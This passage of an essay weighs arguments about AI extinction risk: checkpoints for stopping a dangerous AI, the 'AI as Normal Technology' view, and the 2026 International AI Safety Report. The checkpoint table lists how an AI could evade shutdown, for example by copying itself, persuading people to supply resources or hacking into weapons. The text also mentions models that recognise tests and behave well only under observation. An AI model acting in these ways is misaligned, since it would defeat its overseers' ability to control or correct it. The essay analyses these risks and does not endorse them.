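Russell has a general reply to lists of obstacles. He told AFP that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably couldn't give all the right answers. Walsh finds this kind of argument annoying because it excuses people from describing how the catastrophe would happen. Russell's comparison isn't evidence that the risk is high, because people could make it just as easily if the risk were tiny. He is right, though, that a list of scenarios will be incomplete.

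### The checkpoints argument

Richards and colleagues also see reason for calm because they think people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues list these chances as checkpoints and reply to the argument.

| Checkpoint | Why people could intervene | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | Nobody has to build one | People may not recognise it in time, and every developer would have to refrain |
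| Supplying its resources | It needs power, chips and cables that people provide | It could earn money, or persuade people to supply them |
| Automating the economy | This would take a long time, and robotics is advancing slowly | It might not need people's cooperation to get what it wants |
| Giving it weapons | Governments can keep it away from them | It could hack its way in |
| Switching it off | People would notice the danger | It could keep copies of itself, or become part of systems that people can't do without |

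Richards and colleagues anticipated the reply about persuasion. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software to detect it, as organisations already do against fraudulent emails. These measures would also help against present systems, though it is hard to know how well they would work against a system much more persuasive than any human.

The last four replies are much weaker against an AI that is superhuman in only a few fields. Swoboda and colleagues see two difficulties at the first checkpoint. New abilities sometimes appear in models unexpectedly, and the tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation is also difficult, since no leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 letter.

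One careless developer may be enough to make this checkpoint fail. If each of ten developers has a 95 per cent chance of stopping in time, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten stop is only about 60 per cent. A law that applied to all of them would improve that chance much more than better intentions at one company.

The record for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August, which shows that a company can stop when it is alarmed enough. The institute's experts think there is an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But Richards and colleagues also expected people to know in advance when the danger was becoming serious, and OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the July attack but did not connect them.

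### AI as normal technology

Dignum cites an optimistic view that is more detailed than the checkpoints argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

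In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the slow adoption of AI protects people. Before a company lets an AI system run something important, the system has to prove reliable at less important work. A machine that would seize the world's steel to make paperclips would probably make terrible mistakes with a small order first, and no company would give it more important work. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and restrictions on access. They would rather make society more resilient, so that a mistake anywhere does limited damage, than try to restrict advanced AI to a few organizations.

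This account describes the use of AI in hospitals and banks well. It accounts less well for accidents during development, such as the damage OpenAI's agents did in a test before any customer had adopted them. It also assumes that good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones. If models can recognise tests, they may behave well on small tasks but not on large ones, where bad behaviour would do the most harm.

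Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits to the comparison. In late 2025 they wrote an essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the world within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a system with roughly all of a capable person's abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved. Their main disagreement is therefore about timing, which experts have recently forecast poorly.

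### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, gives no probability of extinction of its own. According to the report, progress in AI between now and 2030 could slow down or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

They report that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control, which some consider implausible and others think could end in human extinction. They found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to escape human control, and that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use.

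The report came out in February 2026, months before the break-ins of that summer. Those incidents give more reason to worry about monitoring, but they don't overturn the report's judgement about current systems, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. Dignum could endorse most of these findings, especially the absence of a percentage. But they don't support her flat statement that there is "no empirical evidence of existential risk", since there is some evidence about the early steps, though almost none about the last ones.

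### Observations that would move each side

Dignum has not said what evidence would change her mind, but her own reasoning suggests some. She treats harmful agents as agents without limits or supervision. The following would therefore count against her:

- An agent in ordinary use, with clear limits and an attentive operator, keeps running after the operator tries to stop it.
- An agent copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and supports itself there.
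- More capable models break clear instructions more often than weaker ones do under the same conditions.

Alignment researchers should become less worried if models show less and less harmful behaviour as they become more capable, in tests they can't recognise as tests. They should be reassured even more if researchers could look inside a model and correctly predict how it would behave in a new situation. If a company or a government stopped a profitable model because of a warning, before any harm occurred, that would strengthen the checkpoints argument. Another survey of AI researchers would add little support to either side.

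More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent. The institute will then check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about extinction.
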